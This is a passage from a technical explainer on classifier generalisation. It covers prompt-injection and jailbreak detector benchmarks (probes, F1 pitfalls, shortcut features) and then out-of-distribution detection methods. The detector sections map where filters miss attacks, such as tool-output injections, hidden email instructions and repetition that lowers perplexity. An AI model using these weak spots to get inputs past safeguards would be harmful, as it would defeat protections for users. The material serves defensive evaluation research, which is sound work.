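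Leaving a category out of the training data tests whether a detector recognises a kind of attack for which it had no labelled examples. This works when the categories are finer than the labels, as when several kinds of attack are all labelled *malicious*. If the bank left out every *transfer* message, its classifier could never give the right answer, and the test would measure only whether it detects that no label fits.

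### Seventeen probes, each missing one dataset

Fomin used linear probes, which classify a prompt from the activations of a frozen language model. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a developer shuffles the data, divides it into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. For the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained 17 probes, each on all the datasets but one, and tested each probe on the dataset left out of its training. The table gives AUROC over all the prompts together.

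| Language model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, a harmless prompt scored higher than a malicious one in about one pair in 250 under cross-validation, and in one pair in 11 when the dataset being tested was left out of training. Accuracy on the left-out datasets may still be slightly overstated, because Fomin used it to choose which layer of each model to use, and because some harmless prompts had exact copies in other datasets.

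Six of the datasets have official test sets, but these came from the same sources as the training prompts and gave an AUROC of 0.997. The next table shows the Llama probe's percentage accuracy on each official test set, and on the same dataset when that dataset was left out of training. The two columns use different prompts from each dataset, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Official test set | Dataset left out |
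|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron (business emails) | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9 | 96.7 |

A developer who tested the probe on only one new source could badly misjudge its accuracy on others. Without Enron in training, the probe flagged 17% of ordinary business emails as malicious, but leaving out SafeGuard barely reduced its accuracy on that dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Results also varied between models. On InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught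 98.9% of attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen caught none, although both had cross-validation scores above 0.99.

Part of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold. These figures use 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 within the six mixed datasets, so a better threshold would not recover all of the lost accuracy.

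Fomin also left whole categories out of training. The Llama probe's accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with both left out, probably because AdvBench and HarmBench are similar and training on one helps with the other. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about 1 point more than leaving out one dataset.

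A leave-one-dataset-out test has the same problem when several datasets were made in similar ways, and it then overstates accuracy on a truly new source. It could also understate that accuracy if the datasets are stranger than what users will type.

Fine-tuned models, like probes, lose accuracy on new sources. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two models on jailbreak prompts. With prompts from nine sources shuffled together, the encoder DeBERTa-v3 caught 95.5% of attacks and the larger Gemma 2 2B caught 97.1%. When the models were trained on four sources and tested on the other five, the figures fell to 47.9% and 66.5%. Some of the fall may be due to harder attacks, because the two tests contain different prompts.

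### Measuring dependence on one dataset

Fomin then looked for the features behind the gap. Single activations in a language model are hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts these activations into a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and each is meant to match one concept. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features.

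A probe gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. Let $w_j^{(-i)}$ be its weight when dataset $i$ is missing from training. The feature's retention is the smallest share of the weight that survives any single omission:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 4 when the probe trains on all the datasets, 3.9 without Enron, 3.8 without AdvBench, and 0.4 without one set of email attacks. Its retention is 0.4/4, or 0.1, so nearly all its weight depends on that set. A negative retention means the feature's weight changes sign when some dataset is missing.

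Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contained attacks hidden in tool output, a feature that correctly recognised such attacks would lose its weight when that dataset was left out. The 14 features don't explain the gap on Llama either, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. Removing them changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information.

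### Seven fixes

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table gives the change in accuracy on left-out datasets, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Setting the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Training against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balancing the two labels within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Giving prompts from large datasets somewhat less weight | −0.5 |
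| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Removing the directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

None of these remedies comes close to closing the gap. The second produced large gains on some datasets but losses on others. Fomin did not search every setting, so better tuning might help a little.

Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry some information about harm too, so a developer can't simply delete them. The effect varied widely between datasets, from a gain of 21 points on one to a loss of 34 on another.

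### When flagging everything gets the best score

Before trusting a score on new data, a reader should work out what a program that flags everything would get. Majhi and colleagues' test set of five unfamiliar sources has 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones, so it is 97% malicious. Flagging every prompt gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.97, and therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.97 \times 1}{0.97 + 1} \approx 0.985.$$

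None of the eight classifiers in their main comparison scored higher, as they acknowledge. The best was Mamba-130M, a small language model that reads text in sequence and has no attention layers. Its F1 was 0.981, with a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 97.5%. That recall means it caught 3,116 attacks, and if those make up 98.7% of its flags, it also raised about 41 false alarms. An appendix reports that it flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts.

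The next table adds balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless prompts allowed through. LightGBM is a conventional classifier based on word and character frequencies. The false-alarm figures for Gemma, DeBERTa and LightGBM are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Classifier | F1 | Attacks caught (%) | False alarms per 100 harmless prompts | Balanced accuracy (%) |
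|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.985 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.984 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.981 | 97.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.795 | 66.5 | about 21 | 73 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.645 | 47.9 | about 19 | 64 |
| LightGBM | 0.412 | 26.0 | about 3 | 62 |

Mamba still ranks first by balanced accuracy, but its lead over Gemma is only about 5 points, compared with 19 by F1. A filter that blocks 42% of harmless prompts would be useless in most products. The test's 100 harmless prompts, all from one source, are too few to certify a good filter. Even if a filter allowed all 100, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

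The unfamiliar sources may also not have been unfamiliar to every model. Gemma's F1 on these same test prompts rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when Majhi and colleagues trained it on a random mix of all nine sources. About 70% of the prompts in that mix went into training, probably including many of the test prompts. Majhi and colleagues do not state whether Mamba's training data included the five test sources. That data did include jailbreak prompts disguised with altered spelling and invisible characters, and they made their disguised test set from the mix of all nine sources. Mamba's 0.981 may therefore not measure accuracy on unfamiliar data.

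Detectors' catch rates should also be compared at the same false positive rate. At its default threshold, Fomin's Llama probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5%. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2. When its threshold was raised to match Prompt Guard 2's 0.4%, the probe caught 20.4% of jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2 may have had an advantage, though, because Meta could have trained it on some of these public datasets.

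### A perfect score and a zero

In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) compared their small detector with several others, including ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector. ProtectAI's detector had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the study, but an F1 of 0.000 on 200 prompts from the public JBB-Behaviors set. Neves and colleagues interpret this as evidence of memorisation, because the 50 prompts may reproduce publicly known attacks that the detector saw in training.

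However, the two sets may test different tasks. Half of the requests in JBB-Behaviors are for harmful content. Someone who asks directly for harmful content isn't trying to override a system's instructions, so an injection detector could reasonably let the request through. Fomin's results for the same detector fit this explanation. The detector caught every attempt to extract a password and 73.6% of jailbreaks, but none of the direct harmful requests.

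Memorisation could still explain part of the results, since ProtectAI may have trained its detector on some of the collections where it did well. The detector also caught only 8.0% of instructions hidden in emails, documents and similar material. This is better evidence of poor generalisation than the zero on JBB-Behaviors, because catching hidden instructions is much closer to the detector's purpose. A researcher could test for memorisation by writing new injections after a detector's release and comparing the results with those on older injections of the same kind.

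The zero is also suspicious because Neves and colleagues present it as the best F1 over all thresholds. On a set where half the prompts are harmful, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, so a complete search would find an F1 of at least 0.667. The detector that scored zero also had an AUROC of 0.600, which means it ranked harmful requests slightly above harmless ones. Their own detector's F1 of 0.714 is only a little better than flagging everything, and at that score it flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

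Majhi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.000 for the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on all three of their jailbreak tests. They argue that its safety categories don't cover prompts that try to manipulate a model. That may explain the zeros on two of the tests. But the third, the set of five unfamiliar sources, includes AdvBench and HarmBench, and the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of the harmful requests from those two datasets in Fomin's tests. The smaller model is probably weaker, but missing all 3,196 attacks suggests a fault in the set-up.

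### Accuracy on the line

For many image tasks, the classifiers that are most accurate on familiar data also tend to be the most accurate on unfamiliar data, which makes testing on new sources less important. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on both kinds of data and found a strong correlation between the two accuracies. The correlation held across architectures, training settings, training-set sizes and lengths of training. The tasks included recognising everyday objects, land use in satellite images, and animals photographed by automatic cameras.

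The line doesn't mean that accuracy stays the same. Suppose models that score 80% on familiar pictures score 60% on new ones, and models that score 90% score 75%. A model with 85% on familiar pictures should then score about 67.5% on new ones. If it scores 72%, its effective robustness, the measure Cohen-Wang and colleagues used for pretrained models, is 4.5 points. Writing $\beta$ for the line, the effective robustness of model $f$ is

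$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\bigr).$$

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, with a weaker correlation for some artificial distortions of small images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. They offer a possible explanation based on simple Gaussian data, where the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance (how much features vary and how they vary together).

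Text classifiers provide clearer exceptions to the usual trend. The 100 BERT runs in McCoy and colleagues' study had almost the same accuracy on MNLI, but their accuracy differed widely on sentences with subject and object swapped. In Majhi and colleagues' study, DeBERTa, Gemma and five classifiers based on word or character frequencies had F1 scores between 0.959 and 0.974 on familiar sources, but caught between 6% and 66.5% of the attacks from unfamiliar ones. The two pretrained models, DeBERTa and Gemma, did best on the unfamiliar sources, which fits the earlier finding that pretraining can raise accuracy on new data above the trend.

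A strong shortcut can even reverse the ranking of models. In the phishing example, the filter that relied on the company's footer was more accurate than the one that relied on the link on familiar emails, but less accurate on new ones. A developer therefore needs labelled data from several sources to check whether the line holds. When all the familiar scores are close to 100%, as in Fomin's cross-validation, they also provide little basis for ranking models.

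### Estimating accuracy without labels

After the bank opens its chat window, it has thousands of new messages and no labels for them. *Average thresholded confidence* is a way to estimate the classifier's accuracy on such messages from its confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) presents the method. Let $s(x)$ be the probability of the top label for message $x$. The developer first uses labelled old messages to find a threshold $t$ such that the share of messages below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new messages below $t$ is then the estimated error on the new messages:

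$$P_{\text{old}}\bigl(s(x) < t\bigr) = \text{error}_{\text{old}}, \qquad \text{estimated error}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}\bigl(s(x) < t\bigr)$$

Suppose the classifier gets 10% of the old messages wrong. If 10% of the old messages have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold $t$ is 0.7. If 25% of the chat messages have a confidence below 0.7, the estimated accuracy on them is 75%. The messages below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong, because only the totals have to match. The classifier also doesn't have to be well calibrated.

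The method misses errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. If customers start asking about mortgages and the classifier labels their questions *lost card* with 94% confidence, the method counts those answers as correct when it estimates accuracy. It would also count Biswas's prompt-injection detectors as correct on the attacks they confidently missed.

Another method, which also requires no labels, measures how often several models agree. It assumes that the line relating the models' agreement on old data to their agreement on new data also relates their accuracy on the two. Suppose pairs of models that agree on 90% of old messages agree on 75% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 94% of old messages agree on 81% of new ones. A model with 92% accuracy on old messages should then have about 78% accuracy on new ones.

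Agreement between models is misleading when they have all learned the same shortcut. None of the 100 BERT runs got more than 4% of the passive sentences right when the word-overlap rule was wrong. The test has only two labels, so any two runs must have agreed on at least 92% of those sentences, nearly always on the wrong label.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 10 such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most worked well on artificial distortions, such as those in ImageNet-C, an altered version of ImageNet. The methods generally failed on natural shifts, such as pictures in another style or from cameras in other places. Earlier studies had mostly used artificial distortions, which probably made the methods look more reliable than they are.

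Of the 29 datasets, 27 contain images and the other two contain Amazon reviews and online comments. Yu and colleagues judged the methods mainly by whether they ranked models or datasets in the right order. A method could rank them correctly and still be wrong about their accuracy, so it might help a bank choose between two classifiers but not decide whether the better one is accurate enough.

### Why no method works for every shift

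A method that estimates accuracy using only unlabelled new data, the classifier's outputs and old labelled data cannot detect a change in how the labels are defined. Suppose a phishing filter has labelled 1,000 new emails that nobody has checked. If the company still defines phishing as it did when it trained the filter, staff would agree with 900 of the labels. If it has changed the definition, they would agree with only 600. The method has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same estimate. An estimate of 75% would be wrong by 15 points in each case, and any other estimate would be further off in one of them.

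Even when the definition of phishing stays the same, the old labels can't show whether a kind of request that never appeared in the training emails is phishing. Every label-free method therefore depends on an assumption about how inputs and labels are related in the new data. For average thresholded confidence, the assumption is that the old threshold still works. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* notes that some threshold would, in principle, give the correct accuracy estimate on the new data, but finding it would require labels from that data.

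The bank can avoid this assumption by labelling a small random sample. If the classifier gets 160 of 200 random chat messages right, its accuracy on all of them is probably between about 74% and 86%. A random sample works less well for rare attacks. If 1% of prompts are attacks, 200 random prompts will contain about two attacks, which is too few to measure recall.

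## How can a single unfamiliar input be detected?

A labelled sample shows how often a classifier is right, but the bank also needs to know which of today's messages it may get wrong. An OOD detector scores how different each message is from the training data and flags the message if the score passes a threshold. The score can come from the classifier's logits, from the vectors inside the network, or from a language model's probability for the text. In comparisons on text, no score worked well on every kind of unfamiliar input. Vectors from a base model that hadn't been fine-tuned best detected changes of style or domain, while vectors from a fine-tuned classifier best detected new kinds of request.

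Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. This share, called FPR95, is in effect a miss rate, and an uninformative score would have a miss rate of 95%. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them OOD, and its detector has a miss rate of 33%, which is about the best average for new classes in the comparisons below. The detector flags 67 of the 100 OOD messages, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about one flag in eight is correct.

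### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the top label:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

Rejecting inputs on which the classifier has low confidence requires no extra model or data, but this method fails when the classifier is confident about an unfamiliar input. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which a detector of machine-written text was tested on ten subject areas, each left out of training in turn. The detector performed well below its usual level in all ten areas, yet for 99.4% of 10,000 test texts, it put the probability that the text was machine-written at 5% or less, or at 95% or more. Rejecting texts with less than 95% confidence would have removed only about 60 of them.

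The energy score uses the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The lost-card message with logits of 4, 1 and 0 and the mortgage question with logits of 1, −2 and −3 have the same softmax probabilities. Their energy scores are 4.07 and 1.07, so a threshold of 3 would accept the first and flag the second. (The usual definition of energy has a minus sign in front, which only reverses the direction.)

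The score also equals the top logit minus the logarithm of the top probability, here 4 + 0.07, so it is almost the same as the top logit when the classifier is confident. Fine-tuning doesn't directly train the overall level of the logits, so unfamiliar messages won't necessarily get lower ones. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared maximum softmax probability with energy on eight pairs of familiar and unfamiliar text datasets. The average AUROC was 0.716 for maximum softmax probability and 0.718 for energy, so the extra information in the energy score barely improved detection on these pairs.

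### Distances between vectors

A developer can also check whether a message's vector lies near those of the training messages. For the Mahalanobis distance, the developer first runs the labelled messages through the encoder and averages the vectors for each label. Call the average for label $c$ $\mu_c$, and let the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describe how the vectors vary around their averages. For a new message with vector $h$, the score is the distance to the nearest average, with a minus sign so that higher means more familiar:

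$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}$$

Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest average is at (0, 0). The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from it on an ordinary ruler. Their Mahalanobis distances are

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{4}} = 1.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{3^2}{0.25}} = 6.$$

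Familiar messages often differ by 3 in the first number and almost never in the second, so the second point is much more suspicious.

This helps only if unfamiliar messages differ in the directions with little variation. If the second number mostly reflects politeness, the detector will flag a rude lost-card message and may accept a mortgage question. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how much unhelpful directions weaken detection on images. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by over 10 points on average. But finding those directions required the unfamiliar pictures, and the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others.

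The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of each class. The developer stores the vectors of all training messages, scaled to length 1, and measures how far a new message's scaled vector $z$ is from its $k$-th closest stored vector $z_{(k)}$:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Suppose a single number represents each message, ignoring scaling. If half of the lost-card messages lie near −2 and half near 2, their average is 0. A new message at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no training message is near it. Its nearest neighbours are about 2 away, so the nearest-neighbour score can show that it is far from the training messages.

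Both distances fail if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs similar vectors. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the vectors for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, little better than guessing.

Some detectors lose information earlier, by averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so one strange phrase in a long text barely changes the average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses the individual token vectors instead. This cut FPR95 from the best previous method's 27.84% to 4.67% in a news summarisation test, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% in an English-to-French translation test. Neither task is classification, and the translation result suggests that better use of the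 vectors can still leave most unfamiliar inputs undetected.

### The probability of the text

A generative language model gives each token $x_t$ a probability based on the tokens before it. To use this for detection, a developer can fine-tune the model on familiar messages, without their labels, and flag new messages that it finds hard to predict. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

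$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Bigr).$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Averaging over tokens matters because raw likelihood, the product of all the token probabilities, depends heavily on length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a likelihood of $10^{-10}$. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.2 each have a likelihood of about $10^{-70}$, even though each token was easier to predict. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, found that raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 when the familiar texts were long newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar ones were short film-review sentences. In almost every comparison between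 a post and a review sentence, the unfamiliar review sentence had the higher likelihood.

Perplexity can fail to flag repetitive text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* includes a test in which premises end with "and true is true" repeated five times. A language model soon assigns the repeated phrase a high probability, so perplexity falls. The AUROC for detecting these texts was 0.196, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. An attacker could exploit the same effect.

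### Comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues avoid the length problem by dividing one likelihood by another:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

A high ratio of the base model's likelihood to the fine-tuned model's suggests that the text is OOD. Suppose the base model gives a familiar long message a likelihood of $10^{-70}$ and the fine-tuned model gives it $10^{-60}$. The ratio is $10^{-10}$, because fine-tuning made the message much easier to predict. If an unfamiliar short message has a likelihood of $10^{-10}$ under the base model and $10^{-11}$ under the fine-tuned one, the ratio is 10. Length affects both likelihoods, so its effect mostly cancels in the ratio.

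The method is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics. The lemma implies that the best possible score for telling familiar text from unfamiliar text is the ratio of the text's probabilities under the two distributions. The unfamiliar distribution is unknown, so the method substitutes the base model, which has learned from a huge range of text.

On the newsgroup posts and film-review sentences, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. That test is easier than it looks because raw likelihood, which here mostly reflects length, already separated the two collections almost perfectly. Reversing the raw score would turn its AUROC of 0.008 into 0.992. On the harder CLINC150 test, where style is no help, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.917 and a miss rate of 38%. A Mahalanobis detector that also used the 150 labels had an AUROC of 0.982 and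 a miss rate of 9%. The labels gave that detector a lot of information that the ratio ignores.

The base model also represents some unfamiliar text poorly. Spammers often misspell words deliberately to get past filters, and such spellings are improbable under both models. On text-message spam, the ratio scored 0.866 and raw likelihood 0.960, but on Enron emails the ratio was better, at 0.991 against 0.721. The ratio also did poorly on short questions. With a model fine-tuned for mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of only 0.214 at detecting general-knowledge questions from one collection. Calculating the ratio for the model's answer instead raised this to 0.638.

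The amount of computing required is a serious drawback for a small classifier. A bank that chose an 86-million-parameter encoder to save computing would have to run two 7-billion-parameter models on every message. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the ratio, computed with the much smaller GPT-2, did worse than a rival method. They attribute their better results to larger models, so smaller models might lose the advantage.

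### Disagreement and sample outliers

An ensemble is a group of separately trained classifiers. If its members give different labels to the same message, the labelled examples probably didn't settle how to treat it. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For $M$ members with average prediction $\bar p$, the disagreement is

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr).$$

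Suppose two classifiers assign probabilities to the same two labels. One gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each label, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each classifier's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is the remaining 0.53 bits. If both classifiers had given 0.5 and 0.5, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero, because both outputs would indicate that the message is ambiguous.

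Li and colleagues argue that disagreement becomes less useful as familiar data accumulates, because the members converge on the same answer even for inputs unlike that data. They illustrated this with a related method, a linear layer with a probability distribution over its weights, applied to fixed features. Its OOD detection got worse as the training set grew.

Whole networks may not converge so fully. If McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs were used as an ensemble, they would disagree about many of the swapped sentences, even though every run was trained on all of MNLI. The ensemble would not flag the passives, because its members shared the same shortcut and would agree on them.

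Outlier exposure, which trains one classifier to be unsure about sample outliers, adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = \text{average}_{\text{familiar}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \alpha \cdot \text{average}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much weight the outliers get in the loss. With three labels, the second term is smallest, at about 1.10, when the model gives each label a probability of one third. If an outlier has logits of 4, 1 and 0, the term is about 2.40, and training pushes the three logits closer together. After training, the developer can use maximum softmax probability as the score.

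The training outliers have to resemble the ones that appear later. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier this way, detection improved on most collections with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. The classifier also lost more than 10% of its accuracy on familiar classes in altered pictures, apparently because it had learned to give low confidence to too many inputs. For the bank, this training could improve the chance of flagging the mortgage question but make the labels for "card gone help" less accurate.

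### New wording or a new kind of request

Arora and colleagues explain why scores based on confidence and scores based on the probability of the text detect different things. Write $\phi_s$ for the semantic features of a text and $\phi_b$ for the background ones, such as politeness. If the two groups are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\phi_b)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \;\propto\; p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y).$$

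The factor $p(\phi_b)$ is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. If customers are equally polite under all three of the bank's labels, an ideal classifier ignores politeness, and a sudden change in politeness won't affect its confidence. Perplexity depends on every word, so it changes with style. But a mortgage question in the usual style consists mostly of familiar words, so it may raise perplexity very little.

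Arora and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa and the similarly sized GPT-2, then scoring texts by RoBERTa's maximum softmax probability and GPT-2's perplexity. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar texts in some of their tests.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
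| Four classes of Wikipedia text | Ten other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Pairs from RTE, another collection | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | HANS | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| Film reviews | The same reviews, edited to reverse the verdict | 0.535 | 0.637 |

Confidence did better in the first two rows, where the classes were new. Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 tests with a new domain, all except the RTE pairs. On HANS, confidence was close to guessing because the word-overlap shortcut led the classifier to give wrong answers with high confidence. Perplexity did better there because the artificial sentences were easy to recognise by their wording. Neither score was much use on the edited reviews, where changing a few words reversed the correct label.

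A low AUROC for confidence isn't always a fault. The film-review classifier was as accurate on the business reviews as on film reviews, so its confidence on them was justified. Perplexity would have flagged nearly all of the business reviews, so a person would have had to check labels that were mostly right.

### What fine-tuning does to detection

A distance score can use vectors from the fine-tuned classifier or from the base model before fine-tuning. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) compared the two using RoBERTa in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* They did not train the base model on the familiar texts, but they did use labels to compute the class averages for the Mahalanobis distance. Each table cell gives the AUROC, then the miss rate.

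| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Fine-tuned vectors | Untouched vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | RTE sentence pairs | 0.945 / 28.5% | 1.000 / 0% |
| Newsgroup posts | CLINC150 queries | 0.964 / 18.9% | 1.000 / 0% |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 0.893 / 61.8% | 0.996 / 0.4% |
| Some news topics | Other news topics | 0.877 / 46.7% | 0.550 / 93.9% |

Without fine-tuning, the model detected texts from another domain almost perfectly because it places each domain in a separate cluster. Fine-tuning splits the familiar domain's cluster into one cluster per label, and texts from other domains end up between these clusters, closer to the familiar texts than before.

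In the last row, by contrast, fine-tuning improved detection. All the news articles came from the same source, so before fine-tuning the model put familiar and new topics in the same cluster and detected almost nothing. Fine-tuning separated the articles by topic. The nearest-neighbour score followed the same pattern but did better with both kinds of vector, at 0.816 before fine-tuning and 0.925 after.

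Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in their wider set of tests, which included tweets and Wikipedia comments. Each average below covers four pairs of datasets for one kind of shift, with the miss rate in brackets.

| Score | New style or domain | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.655 (89%) | 0.778 (57%) |
| Energy | 0.649 (89%) | 0.786 (54%) |
| Perplexity | 0.743 (66%) | 0.610 (93%) |
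| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned vectors | 0.723 (81%) | 0.885 (34%) |
| Mahalanobis, untouched vectors | 0.933 (30%) | 0.742 (71%) |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned vectors | 0.726 (81%) | 0.895 (33%) |
| Nearest neighbour, untouched vectors | 0.927 (29%) | 0.787 (64%) |

The untouched vectors still missed about 30% of texts from a new domain, so the near-perfect results in the earlier study are partly due to easy tests. The long film reviews average 230 tokens and the short ones 19, so a detector that measured only length could separate most of them.

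Chen and colleagues also used length to explain the effect of fine-tuning. While fine-tuning RoBERTa on short film reviews, they periodically tested whether a simple classifier could tell from its vectors how long a sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Neither property matters for telling a good review from a bad one. As fine-tuning went on, both properties became harder to recover, and detection of long film reviews got worse.

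The two trends could coincide without one causing the other, so Chen and colleagues also tried to preserve the pretrained features. They trained the head first, as Kumar and colleagues proposed, and the miss rate on new domains fell from 81% to 60%. That supports their explanation, but 60% is still twice the rate of the pretrained model before fine-tuning, and the miss rate on new classes rose from 34% to 42%.

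Stopping fine-tuning early is a partial remedy. In one of Uppaal and colleagues' tests, the AUROC was 0.955 after one pass through the training data and 0.919 after ten. Freezing the base model would preserve its vectors entirely, but a classifier in which only the head was trained reached 61% accuracy on the newsgroup topics, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning.

A developer can instead keep both models, one for labelling and the other for checking the domain. Chen and colleagues' method GNOME combines the distances computed with each. Its average miss rate over the eight tests was 8 points lower than the best earlier method's. Running a second model of the same size roughly doubles the computing time, but this is manageable for a small encoder.

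### When detection can be learned

A better score might still be found, but mathematicians have proved that no detector can work for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended impossibility theorems first published in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). In their definition, a training method $A$ receives $n$ familiar examples $S$ and produces a detector that also labels the familiar inputs. Its risk $R_D$ is its expected loss on a mixture $D$ of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if

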